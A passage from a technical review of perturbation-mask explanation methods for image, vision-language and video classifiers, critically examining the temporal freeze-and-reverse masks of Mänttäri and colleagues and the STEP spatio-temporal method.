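Trędowicz and colleagues also compared masks for ViT-S/16, the smaller transformer, with masks for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network. Masks from repeated searches on the same network shared about 60 per cent of the total area they covered, while masks from the two different networks shared only 13 per cent. The researchers conclude that the networks rely on different evidence. Their transfer test makes this less certain, because keeping the top 10 per cent of pixels from the transformer's masks gave a class probability of 53.6 per cent on the convolutional network, not far below the 58.8 per cent on the transformer itself. Each network can evidently use much of what the other's mask keeps, so the masks may differ because several regions are sufficient and the searches chose different ones. For the same reason, SEAMS often marks only one or a few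 of the objects when a photograph contains several of the same class.

Whether a region is sufficient also depends on what replaces the rest of the image. Across ten images, the average class probability was 0.934 when the area around the selected region was blurred and 0.682 when it was grey. For one photograph of a spaniel, switching from blur to grey lowered the probability from 0.93 to 0.34.

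### Masks on vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in free text, so there is no single class score to optimise. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, construct one from the answer. They compare the probability of each token, or piece of a word, given the real image and given a fully blurred one, and include only tokens that depend strongly on the image in the score. If the answer names Leonardo da Vinci, the later pieces of the name follow from the earlier ones and depend little on the image.

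Xing and colleagues search for the mask with a version of iGOS++. Like the hybrid objective, it uses one mask to lower the score when the region is missing and raise it when only the region is visible. It again penalizes the mask's area and roughness, with weights of 1 and 10. They added a temporary penalty to steady the early steps because the search had trouble converging and could get stuck in local optima. Using separate masks for deletion and preservation gave slightly better scores but took 19.1 seconds per example instead of 7.4. The search needs gradients, so it requires a model with open weights. They mainly studied LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision and Cambrian, all released by 2024, and added versions of Mini-Gemini to compare vision encoders.

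On MMVP, a set of 300 questions that require close attention to the image, the masks for LLaVA-OneVision had an insertion score of 0.778, compared with 0.589 for the best alternative. The deletion scores were 0.305 and 0.341 respectively. Part of this lead is expected, because the search optimises almost the same quantities that the two scores measure. Xing and colleagues also excluded questions that the models could answer with little help from the image, which left 35 per cent of MMVP. Before these questions were excluded, blurring the whole image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30 per cent for a quarter of the questions.

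They then judged 100 examples by eye. The models often got spatial and reasoning questions wrong even when the mask marked the relevant part of the image. Cambrian was good at counting, though its masks often marked places a person would not have chosen. Xing and colleagues conclude that a model can give the right answer while attending to irrelevant regions. A poor local optimum or a model that needs only part of the visible evidence could also produce such masks. Blurring the objects to be counted while leaving the marked region intact would help distinguish these explanations.

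## The temporal mask: freezing and reversing frames

Mänttäri and colleagues applied the deletion game to time instead of space. Their temporal mask has one value per frame, and 1 means altered, the opposite of the image masks above. The search alters or keeps whole frames, so the mask can identify important moments but not regions within a frame. To find those regions, they used Grad-CAM, computed separately for each frame.

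The temporal mask can freeze or reverse frames. Freezing replaces a frame with a copy of an earlier one, which stops the motion but keeps a picture in place. Reversing plays a run of frames in the opposite order.

The search starts with a mask in the middle of the clip. Each iteration follows the same steps as in the image search, but with freezing instead of blurring. Adam adjusts unrestricted numbers, and a sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns each number z into a mask value between 0 and 1. After 300 iterations, a threshold marks each frame as on or off for display. The search uses the class that the network predicted, so for a misclassified clip the mask explains the wrong answer.

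On their project page, Mänttäri and colleagues list different penalty weights for their two datasets. Something-Something consists of short clips of people doing things with everyday objects, and KTH Actions shows people performing actions such as boxing, waving and running.

| Setting | Something-Something | KTH Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per clip, and so mask values | 16 | 32 |
| Length weight λ₁ | 0.01 | 0.02 |
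| Total variation weight λ₂ | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Exponent β | 3 | 3 |
| Adam learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Iterations | 300 | 300 |

### Freezing six frames

Let xᵢ be frame i of the original clip and yᵢ the same frame of the altered clip. The first frame stays as it is, so y₁ = x₁. Every later frame follows the rule

yᵢ = (1 − mᵢ)·xᵢ + mᵢ·yᵢ₋₁

With six frames and the mask 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, frames 1, 2, 5 and 6 stay unchanged. Frame 3 becomes a copy of frame 2. Frame 4 becomes a copy of the altered frame 3, so it is also a copy of frame 2. The network receives frames 1, 2, 2, 2, 5, 6.

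This works only if the rule copies from the altered clip. Copying each masked frame's predecessor from the original clip would give 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, a short delay in which things still move. In their text, Mänttäri and colleagues say only that a frame takes the value of the previous one, but their pseudo-code copies from the altered clip.

Suppose the clip shows a cup that moves 10 centimetres to the right per frame. In the original it is at 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 centimetres. In the frozen clip it is at 10, 20, 20, 20, 50 and 60, so it stands still for two frames and then moves 30 centimetres in one step. The freeze removes the gradual movement but not the displacement, and a network that compares frame 2 with frame 5 can still detect the cup's direction. The freeze also adds a jump that the original doesn't have. With 16 frames per video, that single step covers between 0.2 and nearly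 2 seconds of action. If the class score falls, either the missing movement or the sudden jump could be responsible.

Freezing until the end avoids the jump. The mask 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 gives frames 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, so the cup never gets past 20 centimetres.

Freezing removes image content as well as motion. If a hand appears only in frames 3 and 4, the frozen clip contains no hand, and a drop in the score may have nothing to do with motion. This can happen in ordinary footage. In a KTH clip of someone running, the masks for both networks covered the frames in which the runner was in view. If such a clip opens on an empty scene, freezing those frames replaces the runner with background. Freezing can also keep an object on screen too long, so that one visible in frame 2 but gone by frame 3 stays for two extra frames. Freezing always copies from an earlier frame, though later methods fill a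 removed frame from the nearest kept one on either side.

The first frame has no predecessor, so no mask can freeze it, and anything visible in it remains under every mask. A mask of six ones gives six copies of frame 1. If the network can identify the class from frame 1 alone, freezing frames won't lower the score much.

During the search, most mask values lie between 0 and 1, so the altered frames are blends. With the mask 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, the altered frame 3 is half frame 2 and half frame 3. The altered frame 4 is half frame 4, a quarter frame 3 and a quarter frame 2, so the cup appears as three faint cups side by side. Nothing in the training footage looks like this apart from motion blur, and the network's response to these blended frames guides the search.

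The mask allows these blends because gradient descent needs them. When mᵢ rises slightly, frame i changes in proportion to yᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ, the difference between the altered previous frame and the original frame i. Where nothing has moved, this difference is zero and so is the derivative. Gradient descent therefore gets no signal to freeze the frames in which the cup rests on the table.

*What Makes a Video a Video* (2018) describes a generator and a frame selector for reducing or removing motion without introducing other artefacts. The freeze operator is much simpler and does nothing to avoid such artefacts.

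### Reversing a run of frames

To reverse, Mänttäri and colleagues first list every frame whose mask value passes a threshold of 0.1. They group neighbouring frames on this list into runs and reverse each run separately. Their example is a 16-frame clip with the mask

0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0

which puts the frames in the order

1, 2, 3, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 14, 16

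Reversing keeps every frame, so a drop in the score cannot come from a missing hand. Frame 6, in the middle of the first run, stays in place, and reversing a run of one frame would change nothing. But reversing also creates jumps. The clip jumps from frame 3 to frame 8, plays backwards to frame 4, then jumps to frame 9. Only reversing the whole clip avoids such jumps.

Reversing an action that looks the same forwards and backwards should have little effect. One cycle of clapping is nearly symmetrical in time, and reversing it barely changed either network's score.

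### What a mask costs

The search minimises a loss that Mänttäri and colleagues print as

L = λ₁·‖m‖₁ + λ₂·‖m‖_β^β + F_c

The first term penalises long masks, and F_c is the class score for the altered clip. They name the second term the total variation norm, but as printed it is the sum of the mask values raised to the power β. That sum contains no differences between neighbouring frames, so six scattered frames would cost as much as six in a row. Since they want the term to penalise masks that are not contiguous, the formula has probably lost a difference sign, and the term should be

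λ₂·Σᵢ |mᵢ₊₁ − mᵢ|^β

as in the image objective. Each sharp edge between a kept and an altered frame then costs 0.02 on Something-Something. The table gives the cost of several on-off masks for a 16-frame clip under this reading.

| Altered frames | Length | Edges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six in one run, away from both ends | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Six in two runs, away from both ends | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
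| Six separate frames, away from both ends | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| The last six | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| All 16 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Freezing six interior frames is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the class score by more than 0.10, for example from 0.90 to below 0.80. With the formula as printed, the penalty would be 0.03 per altered frame, or 0.18 for the same mask, wherever its frames were.

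Some frames can enter a mask without affecting the score. Filling a one-frame gap between two runs adds 0.01 to the loss but removes two edges, which subtracts 0.04. Closing any gap shorter than four frames therefore lowers the loss unless it raises the score. If a run begins at frame 2, switching on frame 1 adds 0.01 and subtracts 0.02, even though it doesn't change the clip, so a mask that starts at frame 1 is not evidence that the network needed that frame.

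As with image masks, the exponent of 3 favors soft edges. The six-frame run and the nine values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 both add up to 6, but the soft mask has eight small steps instead of two large ones, so its total penalty is 0.0625 instead of 0.10. It fully freezes only three frames and turns the other six into blends. Its reported length would depend on the display threshold, which Mänttäri and colleagues don't specify. It would be nine frames at a threshold of 0.1 and three at 0.8.

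The weights also make the two datasets hard to compare. Freezing an entire KTH clip adds a penalty of 32 × 0.02 = 0.64, four times the penalty on Something-Something, so a mask that covers most of a KTH clip has to lower the class score much more to offset its penalty.

### Whether reversal has a mask of its own

The reversal that Mänttäri and colleagues describe does not permit its own gradient-based search, although introducing freeze and reverse as two types of mask suggests one search for each. Raising a mask value from 0.4 to 0.5 leaves it above the threshold, so neither the frame order nor the class score changes. The derivative of the score is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the score jumps. Only the two penalties would still have a gradient, and they would make the mask shorter and smoother whatever the network was doing. A program could avoid this by blending each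 frame with the one at the mirrored position in the run, in proportion to the mask value, but the paper describes a plain reordering.

It seems more likely that they learned a mask with the freeze operator and then reversed the frames it had selected. They report one average mask length for each network and dataset, and their figures show one mask per clip, labelled in the caption as the freeze mask. In their conclusion, they also refer to reversing or freezing the most salient frames, as if both operations applied to the same frames. This evidence is not conclusive, so anyone who reuses the method would need to check the code to be sure.

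If reversal does reuse the freeze mask, the two scores cannot be compared fairly. The search chose the frames because freezing them lowers the score, and reversing a different run of frames might have lowered it far more. A small drop after reversal therefore shows only that the order of those particular frames mattered little. The threshold of 0.1, however, favors a larger drop from reversal, because under the soft mask above, reversal would rearrange all nine frames at full strength, while the freeze fully alters only three.

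### How far the search can move a mask

The listed learning rate of 0.001 is surprisingly low. Adam scales each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a parameter with a steady gradient moves by about the learning rate per iteration, however steep the loss. Over 300 iterations, it moves by about 0.3 before the sigmoid is applied. The table shows how little this changes a mask value.

| Mask value at the start | Lowest value after 300 steps | Highest value after 300 steps |
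|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Moving a frame's mask value from 0.9 to 0.1 would take about 4,400 steps. Fong and Vedaldi applied a learning rate of 0.1 directly to the mask values, so a pixel could go from kept to deleted in about ten steps.

With these settings, the search would barely change a starting mask with clear on and off values. But at least one published mask did not stay in the middle of the clip. For a clip of someone lifting a transparent ruler off a tiled floor, the 3D convolutional network's mask became active during the last four frames. Either the search used settings other than those listed, or the starting values were so close together that small changes could move them across the display threshold. In the second case, the network would have been responding to blended frames throughout, and the on-off mask in the figure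 would be a simplification that the search never tested.

The starting mask could also have differed in length from clip to clip. The paper says only that the mask starts in the middle. If its length was chosen the way Fong and Vedaldi chose their starting circle, the mask would already fit the clip before the first iteration, and much of the variation in mask length would come from this starting rule, which allows only central runs of frames.

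Other results also suggest that the search often stopped early or got stuck. On the project page, Mänttäri and colleagues give scores for 22 more Something-Something clips. In five of them, freezing raised the convolutional LSTM's score, in one case from 0.373 to 0.547. An empty mask would have left that clip's score at 0.373 and added no penalty, so the learned mask had a higher loss than an empty one.

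Mänttäri and colleagues have another explanation for masks that leave the convolutional LSTM with a fairly high score. They say the length penalty often makes the mask too short. This can be only part of the reason, because freezing all 16 frames adds only 0.16 to the loss. The mask with the lowest loss therefore can't leave the score more than 0.16 above that of the fully frozen clip. In one clip of two objects passing each other, the score after freezing was still 0.392. In the examples where the mask was nearly or fully active, freezing brought the score close to 0.1 or below. If a full freeze had done the same here, its loss would have been about 0.26, lower than that of the mask the search found.

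### Trying every run instead

Mänttäri and colleagues name the method in Satkin and Hebert's 2010 paper, *Modeling the Temporal Extent of Actions*, as a precursor. It classifies every possible continuous stretch of a video and keeps the one that gives the highest confidence for a class. This resembles the preservation game more than the deletion game. Shortening the video is a problem for a 3D convolutional network that accepts only a fixed number of frames.

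They give two advantages of their own method. The number of stretches is about half the square of the number of frames, while gradient descent takes 300 iterations for a clip of any length. Unlike a single cut, a learned mask can also mark several separate runs of frames.

The first advantage does not apply to clips as short as theirs. A 16-frame clip has 136 continuous stretches and a 32-frame clip has 528, each needing one forward pass, while the gradient search needs 300 forward and 300 backward passes. The second advantage is real, but for 16 frames an exhaustive search is practical without it. Since frame 1 cannot be frozen, there are 120 ways to freeze a single run and 1,820 ways to freeze two, so testing them all would take 1,940 forward passes. This would be certain to find the best on-off mask with up to two runs, and it would avoid ghost images and need no starting mask or learning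 rate. For 32 frames, the number of ways to freeze two runs rises to 35,960, and gradient descent becomes much more attractive.

Exhaustive search needs no derivatives, so it would also work for finding a separate mask for reversal. A 16-frame clip has 120 runs of two or more frames, and one could compare the lowest score from reversing any of them with the lowest score from freezing a single run.

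## What temporal masks found in two video networks

Mänttäri and colleagues used temporal masks to test whether a 3D convolutional network and a convolutional LSTM, which handle time differently, rely on different parts of a clip. The 3D network's masks were shorter, and they concluded that it concentrates on shorter events. But the two networks also differed in accuracy, size and how well the mask search worked on them.

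### The networks and the clips

The 3D network is I3D, which combines convolutional layers with Inception modules, which apply filters of several sizes in parallel. It has 12.5 million parameters. The convolutional LSTM has 1.3 million parameters and three layers of 32 filters (two layers for KTH). Mänttäri and colleagues found no published convolutional LSTM trained on raw pixels, so they tried several designs and chose the one that classified best. Versions with up to five layers did not perform significantly better. They trained both networks from scratch on each dataset and gave both the same sampled frames.

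Something-Something has over 220,000 clips in 174 classes, such as "moving something up". People perform each action with arbitrary objects, so recognising the object is not enough to identify the class. In KTH Actions, 25 people perform six actions against plain backgrounds. The networks trained on clips of 16 of these people, and the 863 test clips show the other nine.

For the masks on Something-Something, the researchers used 1,575 validation clips from eleven classes on which the two networks had similar F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a network's answers for a class that are right) and recall (the share of the class's clips that it finds). The scores matched only roughly, with I3D higher in all eleven classes and averaging 0.55 against the other network's 0.45. I3D scored 0.94 against 0.79 for turning the camera left, and 0.16 against 0.03 for two objects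 colliding.

### Reversing whole clips

Before using any masks, the researchers played every validation clip backwards.

| Network | KTH | KTH reversed | Something-Something | Something-Something reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional LSTM | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

*F1 for each network's first answer.*

Reversing the frames hardly matters on KTH, probably because its actions can be told apart from a single frame. On Something-Something, it lowers the F1 score by more than half, as expected when reversing an action changes its class.

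I3D loses 79 per cent of its F1 on Something-Something and the LSTM loses 78 per cent, while both lose 7 per cent on KTH. This test therefore provides no evidence that one network is more sensitive to the direction of time than the other.

### Mask lengths and score drops

The masks did differ. Mask length is the number of frames marked as altered. The other two measures compare the original class score (OS) with the score after freezing the selected frames (FS) and after reversing them (RS):

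Drop ratio = (OS − FS) / (OS − RS)

Drop difference = (OS − FS) − (OS − RS) = RS − FS

A high value on either measure means that freezing lowered the score more than reversing did. The table gives averages over clips, with the spread after the ± sign.

| Network and dataset | Mask length | Drop ratio | Drop difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, Something-Something (16 frames) | 6.2 ± 3.3 | 8.4 ± 47 | 0.20 ± 0.3 |
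| LSTM, Something-Something | 9.9 ± 4.1 | 2.6 ± 6.9 | 0.08 ± 0.2 |
| I3D, KTH (32 frames) | 10.6 ± 8.5 | 81.4 ± 174 | 0.57 ± 0.34 |
| LSTM, KTH | 15.2 ± 5.7 | 17.4 ± 45.2 | 0.22 ± 0.18 |

On Something-Something, the average mask covers 39 per cent of the clip for I3D and 62 per cent for the LSTM. On KTH, the shares are 33 and 48 per cent. Mänttäri and colleagues take I3D's shorter masks as a sign that it reacts to short, specific events, and its higher drop measures as a sign that it is less sensitive to reversal.

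The drop ratio is a poor basis for the second claim. If freezing lowers a score by 0.9 and reversing lowers it by 0.002, the ratio is 450, and that clip counts as much in the average as 450 clips with a ratio of 1. To limit this, the researchers excluded clips in which either drop was 0.001 or less. When they lowered the cut-off to 10⁻⁹, the average on Something-Something rose from 8.4 to 215 for I3D and from 2.6 to 4.9 for the LSTM. The filter also removes clips in which reversal made no difference, which are the clearest cases of insensitivity to reversal.

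The project page of Mänttäri and colleagues has 22 additional clips, two chosen at random from each of the eleven classes. The filter would keep all 22 for I3D but only 15 for the LSTM. The mean drop ratios are almost equal, at 5.0 for I3D and 4.9 for the LSTM, and the medians are 1.15 and 1.48, which reverses the published order. One LSTM clip with a ratio of 47 accounts for about two thirds of the LSTM's total. This sample is too small to replace the published averages, but it shows how much they depend on a few clips.

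The same scores suggest another reason for the LSTM's low ratio in the full study.

| Average over 22 clips | Original | After freezing | After reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| LSTM | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Reversal removes 72 per cent of I3D's average score and 51 per cent of the LSTM's, so I3D is more sensitive to reversal by this measure. The LSTM's freeze and reverse drops are close together because freezing is less effective on it than on I3D. The researchers warn against comparing FS and RS between networks in absolute terms, because both depend on the original score. The drop difference has a similar weakness, because although the original score cancels out of its formula, a network that starts at 0.47 has less room for a large difference than one that starts at 0.81.

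They also report a t-test with p below 10⁻⁶ for both drop measures, so the gaps are unlikely to come from the choice of clips. The gaps could still come from the particular networks, because the study reports only one trained network of each type per dataset, and a second training run might give different masks.

### Two objects passing each other

In one clip, two objects move past each other. I3D's mask covers only the frames in which they first pass. Freezing those frames lowers I3D's score from 0.999 to 0.002, and reversing them lowers it to 0.414. The LSTM's score falls from 0.788 to 0.392 after freezing and to 0.537 after reversing.

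I3D's result makes sense for this class. Without the crossing, the video shows an approach and then a jump to a later position, which could also fit "moving closer" or "moving away". The frames of the crossing contribute even in the wrong order, since reversing them leaves a score of 0.414. The drop difference is nearly three times as large for I3D as for the LSTM (0.412 against 0.145), but the drop ratios are almost the same (1.7 and 1.6). Most of the apparent contrast therefore comes from I3D's higher starting score and larger drops overall.

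The results differ for another clip of the same class. Freezing I3D's selected frames lowers its score from 0.997 to 0.007, but reversing them lowers it only to 0.974. The LSTM's score falls more with reversal, from 0.737 to 0.140, than with freezing, which lowers it to 0.490. Both networks labelled both clips correctly. One of these clips alone is not enough to describe how either network recognises passing objects.

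### The handclapping mask

A KTH clip of someone clapping shows a failure of the search. Both networks' masks cover at least one full cycle of the action. Freezing lowers I3D's score from 0.999 to 0.026, but the LSTM's rises from 0.996 to 0.997. Reversal has almost no effect on either network.

The LSTM's mask is penalized for altering frames but doesn't lower the class score. With the KTH penalty weights and the corrected smoothness term, masking ten consecutive frames in the middle of the clip would add 0.28 to the loss, for a total of about 1.28, while an empty mask would give 0.996. So if the reported freeze score belongs to the mask that the search produced, that mask cannot be the one with the lowest loss.

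Thresholding, which rounds the mask values to on or off, might explain this if the freeze score comes from the rounded mask. The researchers describe rounding as a step for visualisation, which suggests that the score comes from the unrounded mask, but they do not say so directly. If it does come from the rounded mask, the unrounded one could have lowered the score during the search by blending frames into pictures with several faint pairs of hands. For a ten-frame run at nearly full strength, the score would have to fall below about 0.72 to justify the penalty.

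This would mean the search worked correctly, but the mask still would not explain the network's decision. If blended frames lower the score and clean copies of a real frame do not, the network was responding to the blending, and the mask is not evidence that it needed the movement in those frames. Under either reading, the red and green markers showing which frames the mask covers do not identify anything the LSTM relied on.

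Repetition probably contributes, because freezing one clap in a clip with several leaves the others visible, just as masking one dog in the photograph of two dogs leaves the second. I3D's collapse on the same clip seems to contradict this, but its mask may cover different frames. Testing each network with the other's mask would show whether the networks differ or only the masks do.

### Where the Grad-CAM maps pointed

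To compare the networks' Grad-CAM maps, the researchers counted the connected patches in each frame's map and measured their distance from the centre. On Something-Something, I3D averaged 1.6 patches per frame, 54 pixels from the centre, while the LSTM averaged 3.6 patches, 97 pixels from the centre. I3D's maps often marked the middle of the picture before anything moved, and in one clip they kept marking it after the object had left. The LSTM's maps tended to stay unspecific until the action began, and then marked hands more than objects.

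The two tools can help explain a mistake when used together. I3D misclassified the ruler clip described above as "taking one of many similar things on the table". In the four frames that its mask selected, the Grad-CAM maps also marked two lines on the floor. Mänttäri and colleagues suggest that the network mistook these lines for more rulers. Blurring the lines could test this.

On KTH the contrast is much larger, with 1.1 blobs per frame for I3D and 32.6 for the LSTM. Resolution may explain part of this, because a finer map has room for more separate blobs. Each LSTM layer and each pooling layer halves the width of the picture, so the last LSTM layer's maps are about 1/32 as wide as the frame in the three-layer network, but 1/8 as wide in the two-layer network used for KTH.

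### Whether I3D relies on shorter events

Mänttäri and colleagues attribute the difference in mask length to how the networks represent time. I3D compresses the time axis across its layers, so its decision depends on a few high-level features, and damaging one of them can change the answer. The LSTM passes its hidden states for the whole clip to the prediction layer. The researchers suggest that an edit must therefore cover more frames to remove enough information.

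This explanation is plausible, but it does not quite support the claim that I3D uses shorter events. A deletion mask has to be long if the network relies on one long event, but also if any of several short events would be enough. Under the researchers' explanation, the LSTM could be using events as short as I3D's and have more of them available. A preservation mask would distinguish the two cases, because a short run of frames would keep the score high only if a short event is sufficient.

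The other differences between the networks should make the LSTM's masks shorter and I3D's longer. The fixed length penalty should shorten the LSTM's masks. Suppose that freezing frames in order of importance removes 40, 25, 15, 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1 per cent of a network's starting score. At a starting score of 0.81, the seventh frame lowers the score by 0.016, which is more than the penalty of 0.01, but the eighth lowers it by less than the penalty, so the best mask has seven frames. At 0.47, the seventh frame lowers the score by only 0.009, so the best mask has six. Higher confidence should also lengthen I3D's masks, because a probability close to 1 hardly falls until the edit has removed much of the evidence. The observed gap is in the opposite direction, so if the search had found the best masks, these two factors would strengthen the researchers' case.

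Lower accuracy could still lengthen the LSTM's masks indirectly, because a network that has not learned the decisive moment may rely on weak evidence scattered through the clip. Each mask also explains the class its network predicted, even when that class is wrong. The LSTM was wrong on 12 of the 22 additional clips and I3D on 7, so in some clips the two masks explain different predictions. Accuracy is unlikely to be the whole reason, since the LSTM's masks are also longer on KTH, where the two networks have similar F1 scores (0.86 and 0.84).

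The effect of model size is harder to predict. With nine times as many parameters, I3D might learn cues that are more specific, which would shorten its masks, or more cues that can replace one another, which would lengthen them.

Incomplete convergence is the most serious problem with comparing the two networks' mask lengths. The researchers note that the networks typically reached different final losses after the same number of iterations, with I3D's generally lower. In the 22 clips, freezing leaves 2 per cent of I3D's average score and 40 per cent of the LSTM's. The comparison is therefore between an edit that nearly eliminates I3D's prediction and one that often fails to do the same to the LSTM's.

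This can make the LSTM's masks too short or too long. A mask is too short if a longer one would have lowered the score further, which the researchers say is true of many LSTM clips. It is too long if freezing raised the score, as in the five LSTM clips mentioned above. I3D had no such clips. If the same share, 5 in 22, held for all 1,575 clips, and the failed masks had average length, counting them as empty would reduce the LSTM's average from 9.9 frames to about 7.7. This would remove more than half of the gap to I3D's 6.2.

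The effect of stopping a search early also depends on the starting mask. If both searches began with the same central run of frames, stopping early would keep both masks close to that length and shrink the gap between them. If the program instead fitted the starting run to each clip, the LSTM's masks would probably have started longer, and an unfinished search would have left them long.

A fairer comparison would measure the shortest freeze that lowers each network's original score by the same proportion, such as 90 per cent. The study gives moderate evidence that one I3D network was easier to disrupt with a short freeze than one LSTM. It gives weaker evidence about the length of the events these networks use, and very little about 3D convolution and recurrence in general.

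### Matched networks and later frame edits

Two of the same researchers returned to the comparison with better controls, though without temporal masks, in *Recur, Attend or Convolve?* (Broomé, Pokropek and colleagues, 2021). The team trained 3D convolutional networks, convolutional LSTMs and a video transformer on Diving48, a dataset of 48 kinds of competitive dive, then tested them on altered clips. In one version, they hid the divers behind plain boxes, leaving only the background visible. The accuracy of a network that follows the dive should then drop to chance, which is 2.1 per cent.

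A 3D network and an LSTM both had a validation accuracy of 50.07 per cent. When the diver was hidden, the 3D network kept 19 per cent of its accuracy and the LSTM kept 14 per cent, which suggests that the LSTM depended less on the background. But when Broomé and colleagues gave all three networks about 14 million parameters, the differences shrank, and the 3D network was the most robust overall. These tests do not measure how long an event a network needs, but they show that a convolutional LSTM can match a 3D network's accuracy on a task that depends on motion, so the mask comparison could be repeated with equally accurate networks. They also show that a network's size can change the apparent effect of its architecture.

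No published study seems to apply the freeze and reverse mask to other networks. Recent work on similar questions mostly uses fixed edits. *MATA* (2026) blanks one frame at a time in eight-frame gymnastics clips and records the change in the network's output. In one example, the change peaks at 0.112 at frame 4 for its own network, while a rival, D²ST, has a flatter profile that peaks at 0.070 at frame 6. This method needs only nine runs of the network per clip and has no optimization that could get stuck in a poor solution, but it misses evidence that appears in more than one frame. *Temporal Preservation over Processing* (2026) blanks, repeats or shuffles preset frames to diagnose video object detectors. One of its edits blanks every frame except the last to measure how well a detector does without information from earlier frames.

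The most similar method that still learns a mask is in *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026). Its temporal mask marks the frames to keep, and the method replaces each of the others with a copy of the nearest kept frame. It uses whole frames rather than blends when it runs the classifier, because blending frames leaves ghost images.

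## One mask over space and time

A temporal mask selects whole frames, so it cannot separate a moving hand from the table behind it. *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives every pixel of every frame its own mask value. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, and blur replaces whatever the mask leaves out. The method extends the extremal perturbations of Fong and colleagues to video and, like them, fixes the size of the kept part in advance.

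### A fixed budget for the whole clip

For a clip X of T frames, each H pixels high and W wide, the search looks for

M_v = the mask M with the highest f_c(Φ(X; M)), where the values of M add up to v·T·H·W

Here v is the share of the clip that the mask keeps, and the operator Φ blurs each frame separately. A clip of 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels has 200,704 mask values. With v = 0.1, the mask can keep about 20,070 pixels, the equivalent of 1.6 frames. These can be a tenth of every frame, or most of two frames and none of the others. Li and colleagues enforce the total by applying the sorted area loss to all the values in the clip together. They call this version EP-3D.

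A simpler design would give each frame its own mask, with the same area for every frame. A frame with no evidence would then keep as many pixels as the decisive frame, so the masks could not rank the frames. Li and colleagues tried this variant but left it out of their test of timing for that reason.

The shared budget can also make the mask flicker. If the program smooths each frame's mask separately, a region can appear in frame 5, vanish in frame 6 and return in frame 7. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, the 2021 follow-up by Li, Wang and colleagues, shows such masks keeping too much of some frames and very little of others. This fragmentation makes it hard to find a mask that preserves the score. Flicker also adds changes over time that aren't in the original clip, and a video network may respond to them.

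### Sliding an ellipsoid through the mask

Penalising differences between successive frames would reduce the flicker, but it also pushes all the frames towards the same mask. Li and colleagues instead require the kept pixels to gather in small neighbourhoods of space and time. They slide an ellipsoid through the mask, 11 pixels wide, 11 pixels high and 7 frames long, and average the mask values inside it at each position. The full method, STEP (spatio-temporal extremal perturbation), minimises

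λ₁·L_S(M) + λ₂·L_K(M) − f_c(Φ(X; M))

L_S is the area loss. L_K sorts the ellipsoid averages and sums their squared differences from a template of ones and zeros, just as L_S does with single values. The original paper sets the number of ones to the kept volume divided by the ellipsoid's volume. The ellipsoid covers roughly 300 pixels, so the template for a 10 per cent mask on the clip above has about 65 ones.

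If the kept pixels are scattered evenly, the mask averages about 0.1 over every ellipsoid, and each of the 65 highest averages adds 0.81 to the loss. If they form one compact volume, the ellipsoids inside it average 1 and add nothing. The term constrains only small neighbourhoods, so the kept region as a whole can form a tube that follows a moving object. In the follow-up, λ₂ starts far below λ₁ and rises to a similar level after the first few iterations.

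The smoothness term doesn't rule out every temporal artefact. A kept region that slides steadily across a motionless object would satisfy it but create movement that isn't in the original clip.

### What the volumes showed about two networks

The original experiments used two networks that take 16 frames as input. R(2+1)D is a 3D convolutional network, and VGG16LSTM computes features for each frame with an image network and passes them to an LSTM. The test videos were 120 clips of human actions from UCF101-24 and 100 first-person clips of kitchen objects from EPIC-Kitchens.

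To keep its original class probability, R(2+1)D needed on average 6.4 per cent of a kitchen clip and 17.0 per cent of an action clip. VGG16LSTM needed 15.7 and 28.0 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that the LSTM ignores a frame when too little of it remains. Another likely reason is that VGG16LSTM averages its probabilities over all 16 time steps to make its prediction. If the mask keeps evidence only in frame 9, the first eight steps can't use it, so the average stays low however clear that frame is.

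The preset areas may also have limited these figures. For VGG16LSTM, the paper lists areas of 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent. If the test used only those, an average of 28.0 per cent means that at least four in five clips were at the 30 per cent maximum, and some may have needed a larger area. The result is consistent with Mänttäri and colleagues' longer freeze masks for a recurrent network, but a share of the volume doesn't show whether the extra pixels come from more frames or from larger regions in the same frames.

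Li and colleagues then checked the masks against human annotations using the pointing game with a 7-pixel tolerance. For a temporal version, they joined 100 kitchen clips to neighbouring background footage and counted a hit when the highest-valued frame fell within the action.

| Method | Objects, R(2+1)D | Objects, VGG16LSTM | Actions, R(2+1)D | Actions, VGG16LSTM | Timing, R(2+1)D | Timing, VGG16LSTM |
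|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 7.1 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 35.5 | – | – |
| EB-R | – | 6.9 | – | 46.5 | – | 57 |
| EP-3D | 8.1 | 6.1 | 47.6 | 47.2 | 34 | 31 |
| EP-3D, equal area per frame | 7.9 | 8.7 | 47.4 | 53.2 | – | – |
| EP-3D, widest Gaussian smoothing over time | 7.7 | 7.1 | 50.3 | 54.3 | 41 | 45 |
| STEP | 9.0 | 9.1 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 47 | 49 |

*Hits in per cent.*

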